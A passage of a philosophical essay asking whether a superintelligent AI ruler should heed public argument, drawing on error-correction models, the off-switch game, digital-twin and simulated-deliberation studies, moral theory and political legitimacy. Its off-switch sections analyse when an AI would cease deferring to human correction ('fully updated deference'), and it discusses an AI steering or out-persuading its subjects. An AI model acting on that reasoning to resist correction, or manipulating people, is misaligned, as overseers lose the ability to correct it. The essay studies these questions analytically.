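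The ruler could turn instead to AIs that other people had built in other ways. Results from current systems suggest that this would help, but less than one might hope. The language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were sometimes all wrong together, and a ruler that relied on disagreement among them would have missed those mistakes. These results come from today's models judging text, and developers who deliberately made AIs differ might do better. The results also don't show how often a model finds a mistake when asked to recheck its own work.

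A critic much weaker than the ruler can still help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the ruler makes 100 mistakes a year, of which 60 are slips and 40 are caused by a fault its copies share. A round of review by the copies catches 95% of the slips it covers and none of the mistakes caused by the shared fault. The public catches 5% of each kind.

| Rounds of review already done | Mistakes left | Another round of copies would catch | The public would catch |
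|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57 | 5 |
| 1 | 43 | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 40.15 | 0.14 | 2.01 |

At the start, the copies are more than eleven times as good as the public. After two rounds, the public is about fourteen times as good as another round of copies, even though the public has not improved.

I made up these numbers to show the pattern, and the 5% may be too generous.

The public would catch none of the 40 if the shared fault came from the human writing AIs learn from, because people would probably have it too. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. People seem most likely to catch faults that come from the AI's training or from its position as ruler, because they have not been through that training, hold no power, and live with the results of its decisions. For example, a woman the ruler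 moved out of the valley has no stake in believing the move went well.

The ruler still decides whether her objection is right, as Frederick decided whether the ten judges' report was. To give her objection a better chance, the ruler could commit itself in advance. Before flooding the valley, it could publish a forecast of how the families would be doing after five years, and name an AI of a different design to re-examine the plan if the forecast failed or the objections persisted.

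The ruler would also have to be careful about winning arguments. Testing one's reasons on other people is useful only if bad reasons tend to fail, and AI systems can already out-persuade expert debaters. A ruler that could talk people in the valley into any plan would learn nothing from its critics' agreement, because they would agree whether or not the plan was sound. Kant held that nobody should want to make a mere persuasion count for other people. A ruler looking for its own mistakes would have a practical motive to follow that rule, by setting out its reasons plainly and letting its critics make up their own minds.

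## Whether argument shows what people want

Most of the mistakes so far were about facts, such as whether a dam would hold or how the families who left the valley were doing. A benevolent ruler also has to know what its subjects want. The subjects seem to be the experts on that, since no survey of the rock can show whether the people of the valley would rather have a reservoir or keep their village. If so, premise 2, that the ruler already has whatever an argument contains, is false for a large class of arguments, however much the ruler knows about dams.

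A superintelligent ruler would have reason to heed public argument as evidence of what people want only if the ruler couldn't work that out without their input. The argument would also have to show something about their wants that their votes, purchases and habits don't.

### An off switch as a source of information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a computer science paper, gives a simple model of why a machine that wants to serve people would let them stop it. In the model, a robot cares only about what is good for the human it works for, but it isn't sure how good a particular action would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch.

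Suppose she presses the switch whenever the action would be bad for her, and never otherwise. Then the robot can't expect to lose by waiting. Let *U* be what the action is worth to her, and count switching off as 0. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

$$\min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

by waiting. The first term is its gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. Both are positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem on free information, because her decision tells the robot whether *U* is above or below zero.

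Now let the ruler take the robot's place. Its plan for the valley is worth +10 to people with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so going ahead is worth 7 on average. People judge correctly 95% of the time, which means that they object to 95% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. If they object to this one, the chance that it is bad rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 68\%$$

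Going ahead would then be worth about −10 on average, so the ruler should stop. But if the ruler had been 99.9% sure that the plan was good, the same objection from equally reliable people would leave less than a 2% chance that the plan was bad, and the ruler should proceed.

| How sure the ruler is that the plan is good | Chance it is bad after an objection | Average result of ignoring objections | Average result of obeying them | Average result of heeding them |
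|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 7.00 | 8.45 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 16% | 9.70 | 9.40 | 9.70 |
| 99.9% | 1.9% | 9.97 | 9.49 | 9.97 |

With these stakes, a bare objection can't change the decision once the ruler is more than about 97.4% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer him an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and he is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people who reason imperfectly. In its model, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

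A very able machine might not stay uncertain about its goal for long. If it defers to people because they know something about that goal that it doesn't, it would do better to learn this from them and then act by itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason left to defer. Doubt that no evidence could settle won't give it a reason, because the machine will do whatever is best on average across the remaining possibilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI raised it in reply to the Berkeley group behind the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the gap in their model, where the human with the switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal.

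But deferring means obeying, and a machine can learn from people without obeying them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show the difference in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* with the example of a person who wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and her AI assistant knows which version its code was written for. Old code scores +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code scores +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. The four combinations are equally likely.

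If the assistant always waits for her permission, she can't tell which code it has, and the best they can average is 1. They average 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because she then knows the code is new whenever it asks. But if she could tell it which system she has, it could decide by itself and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if people can communicate everything they have observed, then in at least one of the best arrangements the AI never waits for their permission.

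Fully updated deference is therefore a good argument against giving people a permanent veto, but it applies only after the machine has heeded them. It gives the machine no reason to ignore them now unless the machine can finish learning what they want.

### Predicting people instead of asking them

The ruler might stop consulting people early if it could predict what they would tell it. Isaac Asimov imagined this in his 1955 story *Franchise*. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) retells the story, in which a supercomputer called Multivac picks one "voter of the year", interviews them briefly, and decides who should run the country.

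Researchers now build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular real person would. In the best-known attempt, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The first results attracted attention because the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and more kinds of information.

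| Way of predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, politics and the like | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

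A figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer for everybody would already score about 75% on that measure. Still, the best simulations close most of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, and they may eventually predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. For example, a woman who favours the reservoir on nine days out of ten will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but someone who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

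When people played games for real money, the simulations predicted their choices no better than guessing the average. The simulations tended to choose what would earn the most, which people often don't, and two hours of interview did nothing to correct this.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, and it was lower on politics. Twins built from those 500 answers were barely more accurate than twins given no information about the person, 74.8% against 73.4% on the researchers' scale. Averaging all the twins' answers estimated public opinion about as well as asking ten people.

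The twins' answers also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern about targeted advertising intruding on privacy, than those of the people they copied. An AI that used such simulations to gauge opposition to AI rule might underestimate it.

Some of these faults look temporary. Peng and colleagues' digital twins behaved more like the underlying model than like the people they copied. But Park and colleagues' richest simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation only 64% of the time. A superintelligent ruler with years of records on everybody should be able to simulate people much more accurately, and probably wouldn't need most opinion polls.

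The ruler should be slower to stop consulting people with unusual views. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, compared simulated answers with those that members of a survey panel later gave. The simulations did best with common types of respondent and questions that most people answer alike, and worst with subjective questions and rare answers. Good average accuracy can hide this weakness. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality tests, models' errors were often low because their predictions stayed close to what people in general would score. The ruler would most want to hear from someone with a rare reason for opposing the reservoir, but that is the person it is most likely to replace with somebody typical.

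### What reasons add to a vote

A ruler that could perfectly predict how people will vote would still have a lot to learn about what they want. In 2017 a panel of 471 South Korean citizens had to decide whether their country should finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were about 30% complete. They voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish them. Yet Power Magazine reported that 53.2% of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, and only 9.7% wanted it to rely more. A government that knew only about the vote to finish the reactors might have ordered more of them.

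The vote did not record the voters' reasons. Those reasons matter especially to a ruler that knows more than its subjects about everything except what they want, because an objection usually mixes a want with a belief. Suppose the ruler thought there was a 10% chance that the reservoir was a bad plan, and a woman's objection raises that to 68%. If she explains that the water will cut off the only road, and the ruler knows that it is building another, her objection is no longer evidence against the plan and the chance returns to 10%. If she explains that her children are buried in the churchyard, the ruler's superior knowledge of roads is irrelevant. Her vote would have been the same in both cases. A refusal to sell her house would be ambiguous in the same way, since she might love the house or doubt that the money will ever arrive.

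People who give reasons can also attach conditions to what they want. Say 60 of the valley's 100 households oppose the plan, but 35 of those would accept it if the dam were half a mile upstream, where it would spare the churchyard. The ruler could raise support from 40% to 75% by moving the dam. It can't learn this from a vote on the original plan, or from accurately predicting that vote. It could ask about the other site, but it would first have to realise that these households object because of the churchyard.

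How strongly people feel is harder to learn from argument. A vote counts someone with a mild preference for cheaper water the same as someone who would be heartbroken to leave. A pamphlet lets people say how much they care, but someone with a mild preference can claim a strong one, and a good writer will seem to care more than a bad one. The ruler would learn more from what people give up, for example when a family turns down an offer of twice what its farm is worth.

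People may also hide their reasons or not know them. A landowner who fears losing rent might argue instead that herons need protection. A ruler that knew his accounts could often detect his real concern, but it would then be using his argument as evidence of what he wanted rather than accepting the reasons he gave.

People could give the same reasons in private interviews, so none of this requires public argument. But the ruler would then learn what each household wanted before the households had heard one another.

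### Wants that people form by arguing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people prefer one gamble when they have to choose and a different one when they have to name a price. Someone might choose a nine-in-ten chance of £10 over a one-in-ten chance of £90, and then demand more money to give up the second than the first. She doesn't seem to be relying on a fixed ranking. This work led to the view that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result.

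This can't be true of everything people want, since they want to avoid pain however they are asked. It is most plausible for unfamiliar questions, and many public decisions are unfamiliar to most of the people they affect. Revel and Pénigaud argue that political preferences depend on the setting in which people decide, and that a public has no will independent of the procedure used to find it. In their view, there are only more or less reasonable representations of that will, and a government should use them like a compass rather than a fixed landmark.

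The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s as an alternative to asking people for opinions they haven't thought about. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the poll is meant to find out what a representative group of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Members of the group answer a survey, study the subject, discuss it in small groups, and answer the survey again. Large changes in average opinion between the two surveys are fairly common.

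The South Korean panel was a poll of this kind. According to Participedia, 478 people attended an orientation in September and later received a 70-page book with a chapter written by each side. Among those who took a side, the share who wanted to finish the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the material and heard presentations, and 59.2% after three days of discussion in October.

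These figures suggest that people have views that can be predicted before they argue. A government that wanted only the majority's view could have stopped after the first survey, and the small change in opinion came before the three-day session. But the figures leave out people who were undecided at first, most of whom ended up in favour of finishing. They also don't show shifts in opposite directions. The head of the commission said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views, as Jung (2017) reported in *The Korea Times*.

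*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of hidden movement in two large online deliberative polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, by checking whether people kept their places relative to one another. Their order stays the same if everybody becomes two points more favourable to a proposal, but it changes if some supporters and sceptics switch sides. On 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, the participants' order changed more than that of a control group who only answered the two surveys.

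In a third event, the researchers matched 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups with members' later views. When speakers in a group expressed more support for a proposal, the group tended to move further towards it, including members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views, but not where they raised points new to the group, which suggests that discussion does more than pass on information. The researchers didn't control what people said, so they can't be sure that the statements caused the changes.

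If what a person wants after a discussion depends partly on who else took part, the ruler would face a difficulty that better records can't remove. The woman with the farm might come to want different things after talking with different groups, and none of those discussions has happened yet.

### Simulating the discussion

The ruler could reply that it will simulate the rooms as well, by copying everyone in the valley, letting the copies argue for as long as they like, and seeing what they end up wanting. People already try this with current models, but so far it works badly.

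In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the South Korean poll. They used each of six language models to simulate 498 citizens from the records of real respondents, gave the simulated citizens summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six.

| Stage | Real panel in favour of finishing the reactors | Simulated panels, lowest to highest |
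|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority against the reactors, although all six models answered correctly, when the researchers asked them directly, that the real panel had supported them. The simulated citizens also had little influence on one another. When each saw only its own earlier statements, the results differed from those of the debates by at most 9 percentage points. Between 81% and 93% changed sides when the researchers presented an opposing argument as their own earlier statement. They were less likely to change sides if the same argument came from another participant than if it had no stated source.

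Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this. In the team's other simulated debates, the speakers were respectful, answered one another and offered reasons on both sides. A ruler that judged its simulations by how sensible the discussion sounded could be badly misled.

These simulated citizens were crude, because the models had only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and the citizens had no experts to question. Better information about people helps. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain read online comments on three topics and said whether their views had changed. When the researchers gave the models each person's real starting view, five of six showed no overall bias in predicting where people ended up, whereas all six failed without it. But even with this information,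 the simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones did, though by less, and the models misjudged which comments people would find convincing. *DEBATE* (2025), a collection of real discussions among 2,788 people in 697 groups, shows that simulated groups also come to agree far more than real ones. Training the models on human discussions reduced this fault but did not remove it.

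A superintelligence could presumably overcome most of these problems, but it would need a few real discussions to learn from, and occasional new ones to check that its simulations were still accurate. South Korea used 471 people to represent a country of about 51 million, so a ruler that wanted only to calibrate its simulations could convene a small panel now and then and ignore almost all public argument.

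Suppose the ruler has done this and its simulations are as accurate as possible. It runs the valley's discussion a thousand times, varying who speaks first and which neighbours are grouped together. If the copies reject the reservoir in 980 of the runs, the ruler has excellent evidence of what the real residents would come to want, and the residents' pamphlets will probably add little. Whether a simulated agreement could bind the real people is a question about legitimacy, which accuracy alone won't answer.

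If the simulated copies of the residents reject the reservoir in 510 runs and accept it in 490, the ruler has learned that the outcome depends on accidents, but not how the real discussion will end. The residents will argue about the reservoir whether or not the ruler asks them to, and they will then have to live with the decision and with whatever they have come to want. If they come to see the valley as the one thing they could never give up, flooding it will harm them more than it would have before they talked. The ruler would have to follow the real discussion to find out whether their wants had changed in this way.

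The ruler could instead steer the discussion towards the reservoir, since it would know which opening speech led to which result. But the residents' contentment would then be no better evidence for the plan than the agreement of critics the ruler had persuaded. To get real evidence, the ruler would have to let the residents finish arguing without interfering, which could take longer than construction of the dam can be delayed.

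## Whether the ruler would also know better about right and wrong

Even a ruler that knew everything its subjects wanted would have to decide whose wants should give way when they conflict. Someone who calls a plan unfair is making a claim about right and wrong, and the ruler would have less reason to heed her if it also understood morality better than she did. Whether it could depends partly on what makes a moral claim correct, which philosophers dispute.

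Suppose the ruler has finished the dam and has a surplus from selling the water. It can spend the surplus on people alive now or on people who will live later. It has three plans, and nobody disputes its forecasts for them. A payout would give 1,000 living people 12 extra units of lifetime welfare each. A new village would allow 500 extra people to exist, with very good lives worth 50 units each. A new town would allow 4,000 extra people to exist, with modest lives worth 10 units each.

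Bentham's Bulldog mentions three philosophical views of such choices. Totalism adds up everybody's welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some level, here 20 units, and as bad if it is below. On person-affecting views, there is no moral reason to bring extra happy people into existence.

| Plan | Value on totalism | Value on a critical-level theory | Value on a person-affecting view |
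|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Village | 25,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Town | 40,000 | −40,000 | 0 |

Totalism favours the town, the critical-level theory favours the village, and the person-affecting view favours the payout. More facts about dams or towns would not show which view is right.

### Moral truths that are there to find

Moral realists believe some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, just as 83 times 97 was 8,051 before anybody multiplied them. If they are right, one of the plans may be best, and a better reasoner would have a better chance of knowing which.

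The moral part of Bentham's Bulldog's case for handing decisions to AI relies heavily on this possibility. He points out that past societies made terrible moral mistakes, such as oppressing people for their race or religion, and doubts that ours is the first to make none. His example of a present mistake is the neglect of wild animals' suffering, which he thinks most people have never considered. He also thinks that moral mistakes will do more harm as technology improves. A future that was ideal on a critical-level theory might achieve about 1% of its potential value by totalist standards. He guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the best one, and that a future nobody steered by moral views would be worth less than a tenth of that. These guesses explain why he worries so much about getting the moral theory right.

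He therefore wants AIs that change their values in response to good arguments, instead of keeping the values of their makers. In his plan, though, people supply their arguments mostly before the handover. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a ladder on which human philosophers grade the first AIs for the quality of their reasoning, those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The method depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. After a few generations the human graders would no longer be needed, and the AIs would mostly be responding to one another. He expects people to be poor listeners by then, and thinks most of them wouldn't care if an AI told them that wild animals' suffering mattered a great deal.

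His case doesn't exclude human arguments, because an AI that changes its mind when an argument is good has no reason to ask who wrote it. But it does make them look less necessary. He expects AIs to progress quickly in philosophy because, he notes, it needs hardly any contact with the physical world. People also have no local knowledge of the critical-level theory like the knowledge the Cumbrian farmers had of their sheep.

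His main doubt about AI philosophers is more helpful to the human critics. He sees about a 60% chance that people could ever build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't put it higher partly because careful reasoning might only make a mind's beliefs consistent, so a mind with mistaken moral intuitions could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. All three views in the table are consistent enough to have able defenders, so the ruler would have to rely on intuitions at some point to choose between them.

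Many people recoil from what philosophers call the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The ruler would have to judge whether they recoil because they see that something is wrong or because they can't imagine large numbers. It would learn almost nothing from one more pamphlet expressing horror, since it would already know that people feel that way. An argument about whether to trust the horror could still be useful, though the ruler would have thought about that too.

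Bentham's Bulldog also reports a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for testing how AIs reason about questions that nobody can check. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which did best on checkable questions such as forecasts, and then trust that one about ethics. This would test an AI's reasoning well but its moral intuitions less well, because an AI could forecast harvests very well while starting from the wrong moral view of pain.

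### What people would think after reflection

On a second account, what is right depends on the attitudes people would hold if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. This makes human attitudes the data of ethics, but the ruler might still not need to listen to the people who hold them. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth consists of what people would care about under certain conditions, AIs could discover it more easily, because predictions about people can be verified.

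His example shows that the prediction would not be enough. Suppose that after reflection 50% of people would be totalists, 30% would take a person-affecting view and 20% would hold a critical-level theory. He suggests that the AI should decide as a parliament with those proportions would, but he doesn't say how the parliament would vote. If each member voted for their favourite plan, the town would win with half the votes. If the ruler instead averaged the values in the table, weighting each view by its share of supporters, the village would win with 15,500, against 12,000 for each of the others. This average assumes that a unit of value means the same on every view, which is hard to justify. The ruler could also divide the surplus among the three views in the ratio 50 to 30 to 20.

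A superintelligence could do all these calculations in an instant, but choosing between them is also a moral question. It could work out what people would think about that question after reflection, but they might still disagree. It would also have to decide what counts as reflection, since people might reach different views after a week of reading alone than after a year of arguing with their neighbours.

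The ruler's own conversations with people could distort its data on their moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers had a chatbot discuss an immoral event with each participant for about five minutes. They told it to make lenient participants judge the event more harshly and harsh participants judge it more leniently. The conversations produced lasting changes in the participants' values. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also found that an AI's counterarguments substantially changed people's moral judgments, though the experiment had no comparison group that heard counterarguments from a human.

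The ruler would therefore have to let people argue about the surplus among themselves, as with the residents of the valley. It would then have a reason to follow public argument closely, though mainly as evidence of where people's reflection was leading. It might take an argument it thought poor very seriously if most people, after long thought, found it convincing.

### Answers that people have to make together

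The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought that moral questions require real discussion. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects to how Kant framed his central moral test, which asks whether a person could will that everyone follow the same principle. Kant wrote as if each person could apply the test alone. Habermas thinks Kant could assume this only because he took people to be similar enough for anyone to imagine being in anyone else's position. When people understand themselves and the world in very different ways, they have to examine a rule together, each from their own point of view.

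According to his "discourse principle", a moral rule is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in such a discussion. He also distinguishes agreement in ethics from agreement in science. Agreement among engineers that a dam is sound is a sign that it is, whereas agreement on a rule for sharing a surplus helps to make the rule valid. Philosophers call such views constructivist, because on them people partly make the right answer instead of finding it.

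If this is correct, the ruler can't know the whole answer before the discussion, however intelligent it is, because part of the answer depends on the discussion taking place. Predicting the result would not settle it, just as a matchmaker's certainty that two people will marry doesn't make them married.

The words "could accept" in the principle create a difficulty, because they suggest that a good enough simulation of the discussion would do. But Habermas calls each individual's yes or no "nonsubstitutable", meaning that nobody else can give it. He also thinks moral insight combines discovery with construction. The ruler might therefore discover by itself that some rules could never win agreement, such as one that gave the whole surplus to people with blue eyes, and leave its subjects to choose among the rest. Some realists could accept a similar division of labour, if they think the moral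 truth rules out some plans and permits several others.

The surplus is an awkward case for this account of morality because some of the people it concerns can't take part in the discussion. The living could all agree on the payout while nobody spoke for later generations. The discussion also has to settle whether the people of the village and the town will ever exist, so it isn't clear whether they count as people it concerns. Somebody would have to argue on behalf of future people, and a ruler that could forecast their lives in detail would be well placed to do it. The living might also never agree. Habermas could say that no rule was then valid, but the ruler would still have to do something with the money, even if that meant leaving it in the bank.

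Constructivism gives the subjects' arguments more weight than the other two accounts do, because the arguments help to produce the answer and are more than evidence of it. But it can't persuade a ruler that rejects it. A realist ruler would regard an agreement on the wrong plan as a shared mistake. (Whether people's agreement gives the ruler the right to impose a rule is a question about legitimacy, and it arises on all three accounts.)

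### People who notice first

Even if the ruler knew the correct moral theory, it would still have to notice when something violated that theory. People who suffer an injustice often notice it first, since those who benefit have little reason to look.

Carmita Wood, an administrative worker at Cornell University, left her job in 1974 after a professor repeatedly made unwanted advances to her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She was too ashamed to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office refused the claim. She took her story to Lin Farley, who was teaching a course at Cornell about women and work. The women there discovered that they had all been through something similar. In 1975, while planning a public meeting about it, they found they had no good name for it, and one of them suggested "sexual harassment".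 The journalist Susan Brownmiller recorded these events, and the philosopher Miranda Fricker made them a central example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), her book on the wrongs people suffer as knowers.

A defender of premise 2, that the ruler already has whatever an argument contains, can reply that a superintelligence would have noticed this sooner. It would have seen that women kept leaving jobs under certain men, and could have asked each of them why more tactfully than a benefits official. It could also have compared millions of stories, while Farley's group found the pattern from a handful.

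That is a strong reply, but it assumes that the ruler would have thought the departures worth comparing. The files listed "personal" reasons, and a mind trained on what people had written before 1975 would have read a great deal that treated such behaviour as flirtation. Wood also couldn't explain what was wrong when an official asked her in private. She and the others understood it better after they had talked to one another, so their discussion did more than pass on complaints they already had. The victims saw the injustice before human institutions did, but the case can't show that they would have seen it before a superintelligence did.

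People can also be sure they have been wronged when they haven't, as the miller Arnold apparently was. The ruler should treat a sincere complaint as a reason to look more closely, and might then disagree with the person complaining.

Some experiments suggest that AI systems have been weak at noticing which details matter morally. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had six language models and ordinary people analyse moral problems, and asked other people to judge which analyses were better. On 12 cases from earlier research, in which the writers had already picked out the morally important details, every model did at least as well as the people. But on 12 new cases that mixed the important details with irrelevant ones and avoided moral language, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. The comparison was a little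 unfair to the models, since the researchers had chosen the best human answer for each case. All six models are now old, so later ones may not have this weakness.

### What ratings of AI moral reasoning can show

People tend to rate AI moral reasoning highly when they don't know which answers come from a machine. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared explanations by the language model GPT-4 with explanations by undergraduates, and rated GPT-4's higher in almost every respect. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to GPT-4's writing style.

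Style is less likely to explain the results of *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), because GPT-4 was given a sample of its human rival's writing to imitate. The rival was the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. People who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice more useful in 57% of choices. A small group of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics preferred it in 55.5%, which could easily be chance. In a second study, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser before people had seen any advice. When they saw both pieces of advice, this fell to 53.2% with the sources labelled and 46.3% without labels, so the choices depended partly on what people thought of machines.

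Zhu and Lazar (2026) examined the content of models' moral reasoning in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, using dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Models' essays had covered only about 60–75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists instead, the models included 84–89% of them. Models in general also raised many points that the philosophers had left out. This is decent evidence that a ruler would already know most of the considerations in a typical pamphlet. But four small, much weaker models included 81–86% of the philosophers' points, so listing considerations can't be a very demanding test of moral judgment. Any competent list for the surplus would mention both the living and the unborn without settling how to weigh them.

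Models also do well at finding ways out of a dilemma, which counts against the hope that people would at least be more inventive. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), human-written compromises won only 29% of overall comparisons with those written by three models, and human attempts to reframe the problem won 24%.

A good explanation may still have little to do with what the system would do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their explanations belonged to the highest stages of a scale of moral development. But some models gave these explanations for choices that belonged to much lower stages.

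The raters also have no agreed set of correct answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from the verdicts of a single medical ethicist because it had no way to handle two who disagreed. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, the judges rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, so either the philosophers were no better or the judges couldn't tell that they were.

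This matters most if the ruler is wiser than its subjects. If slaveholders in 1780 had rated moral advice, they would probably have given low marks to anyone who told them to free their slaves at once. High ratings can show that an AI reasons in ways people already admire, but neither high nor low ratings can show whether it understands right and wrong better than the raters do.

People may also rate an adviser highly because it agrees with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person. They rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy, though it had no detectable effect on what they gave. The AI endorsed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with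 47% for the human advisers.

When the researchers had the model decide alone, it gave all £97 to the charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, it averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's point of view. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to change their values in response to argument, but a ruler that accommodated people in this way would give way to bad arguments as well as good ones. Its subjects would have some influence over its moral judgments, but they couldn't be sure that better reasons would give them more.

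## Whether argument is needed to make rule legitimate

Suppose the ruler is right about the reservoir in every respect. The rock is sound, most people want the water, and the plan is fair to the families who will have to move. A woman in the valley could accept all this and still ask what right the ruler has to evict her. She is asking about legitimacy, which is the right to rule and to have people treat one's decisions as binding. A ruler could govern well and still lack it. If the ruler needs its subjects' arguments to have this right, it would have a reason to heed them besides learning from them or fearing the people who made them, and premise 1 of the case against heeding would be false.

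Sociologists often use "legitimate" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe in it, whether from tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in its legality. A ruler that could out-argue all its subjects might acquire that kind of legitimacy within weeks. But the woman in the valley wants to know whether the ruler actually has the right to rule, and people can be wrong about that.

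### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing best to having a right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know far better than her patient which operation he needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent.

Estlund divides the right to rule into authority and legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to give people duties by issuing commands. Legitimacy, in his narrower sense, is moral permission to issue and enforce those commands because of the process that produced them. Without authority, the ruler's order would give the woman no duty to leave her house. The ruler would need legitimacy to remove her without doing wrong.

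Someone might still find a principle that connects expertise to the right to rule, so Estlund has to explain why expertise isn't enough. He argues that if those who know best should rule, then whoever has the true religion should rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. He thinks a justification for ruling must instead be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A false view can qualify, but not a crazy or vicious one, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others.

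The ruler's intelligence doesn't remove this obstacle. Someone who sees no moral reason to bring extra happy people into existence is neither crazy nor vicious. If the ruler floods the valley mainly so that a future town can exist, it relies on a moral view that such a person can reject from a qualified standpoint. On Estlund's account, the ruler would need another justification, even if its moral view were true.

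Critics doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reaches a similar conclusion without drawing such a line. He asks how obeying an expert could help the person who obeys. Say a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't perform the treatment himself tells another passenger how to do it. She ought to obey, because she has a duty to help and will do it better under his direction. His expertise makes up for her ignorance, but only if she can recognise a doctor more reliably than she could work out the treatment.

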